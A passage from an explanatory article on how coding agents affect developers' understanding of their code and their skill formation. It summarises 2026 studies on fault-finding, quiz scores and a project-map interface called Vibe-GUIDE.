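| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking for faults | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Found faults that people attributed to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

AI saved about ten minutes of writing and added half a minute to the search for faults. On these figures it was well worth using, even though people found fewer faults. But each task involved a single function, and several participants expected the difference to grow with the size of the program. Participants had also helped write the code by prompting for it, correcting it and fitting it in. Someone who leaves an agent alone for an hour does less of that, and the result may be more like unfamiliar code to them.

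People may not notice the gap. Of the 33 participants with usable ratings, 18 said they understood both pieces of their code equally well. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One moved on as soon as the tests passed and called it "a problem for my future self".

The effect on skills that people are still learning may matter more. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a Python library none of them knew, then gave them a quiz. The randomly chosen half who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. Anthropic reports that the gap was largest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not significant.

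Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ (2026). But the participants chose how to use it, so the first group may have been keener to learn. All the participants also used a chat assistant rather than an agent. A study of 54 students cited by Oertel and colleagues suggests that agents could have a larger effect. Students who built a website with a coding agent could recall and explain much less of their own code than students who used a chatbot.

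All of these experiments tested people soon after a short task, and there is much less evidence about cognitive debt over months. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes teams that knowingly accepted code before they could explain it. Some then handed the bugs back to the agent and relied on tests to check the repairs. One developer said, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". This can work for years if the agent keeps finding the cause of each bug, but when it doesn't, the team has to start learning the program during a failure.

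An optimist could compare agents to compilers, since hardly any programmers read the machine code that a compiler produces. Software is no worse for it, because a compiler follows fixed rules and its users rarely have to check its output. The comparison already works well for the label page, and it will become stronger as agents' choices become more reliable. But the volunteer's request for a reset link left three decisions open, and somebody has to be able to judge how the agent made them.

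*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of how people use AI show them using skills they already have, but reveal little about whether anyone is acquiring new ones. Anthropic's 400,000 sessions have this limitation. Experts did well in them, but most of those experts had presumably learned their subjects before coding agents existed. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from an online site where they could use AI to supervised contests where they couldn't. Two people with the same AI-assisted results online may have very different skills, and Yao's findings suggest that qualifying for the supervised contests separates those who practise with AI's help from those who let it replace their practice.

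Seven participants in Oertel and colleagues' study asked for code in smaller pieces so that they could follow it. Another seven avoided AI when they worked on hobby projects or learned something new, because they wanted to understand and control what they were building. Hobby projects are the safest place to vibe code because faults do the least harm there, but they are also among the best places to learn to program. Which practice suits a hobby project depends on whether the developer wants a finished program or wants to learn.

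### An interface for keeping track of an agent's changes

Better tools might let people delegate without losing track. For *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues built an interface that displays a live map of the project beside the agent chat. The map shows up to eight parts of the program, labelled by what they do, with arrows between parts that work together. A part blinks while the agent works on it and stays highlighted after it has changed.

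The researchers randomly assigned 16 developers to use the agent with the map or with the chat alone. Each developer made three changes to an existing Python program, each building on the last, with 15 minutes per change. With the interface still open, they then took a test on how the program worked.

Everyone completed every task, and the map made little difference to overall understanding. The median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it, so the typical developer in either group earned little more than a third of the points on features just built for them. The groups seemed to understand different things. Questions about how parts of the program fit together accounted for 37 of the 44 points earned by the group with the map, compared with 27 of 44 for the group without it. Developers without the map were better at saying exactly where a piece of code was, which is easier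 to look up later.

The developers with the map also took about as long over the later changes as over the first, while those who only had the chat typically slowed by four and a half minutes. The map group trusted the agent slightly less, with a median of 17 out of 20 compared with 18. With eight people in each group, any of these differences could be due to chance, and the researchers had not originally planned to compare how much people slowed down. A Claude model marked the tests, and no human marked them for comparison.

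All eight developers who had the map of the program admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them, although none would unconditionally let the agent make such changes to their own projects. The tasks came with tests they could watch pass, and people in both groups described pasting the instructions straight into the agent. Someone who can finish a task that way has little reason to study a map.
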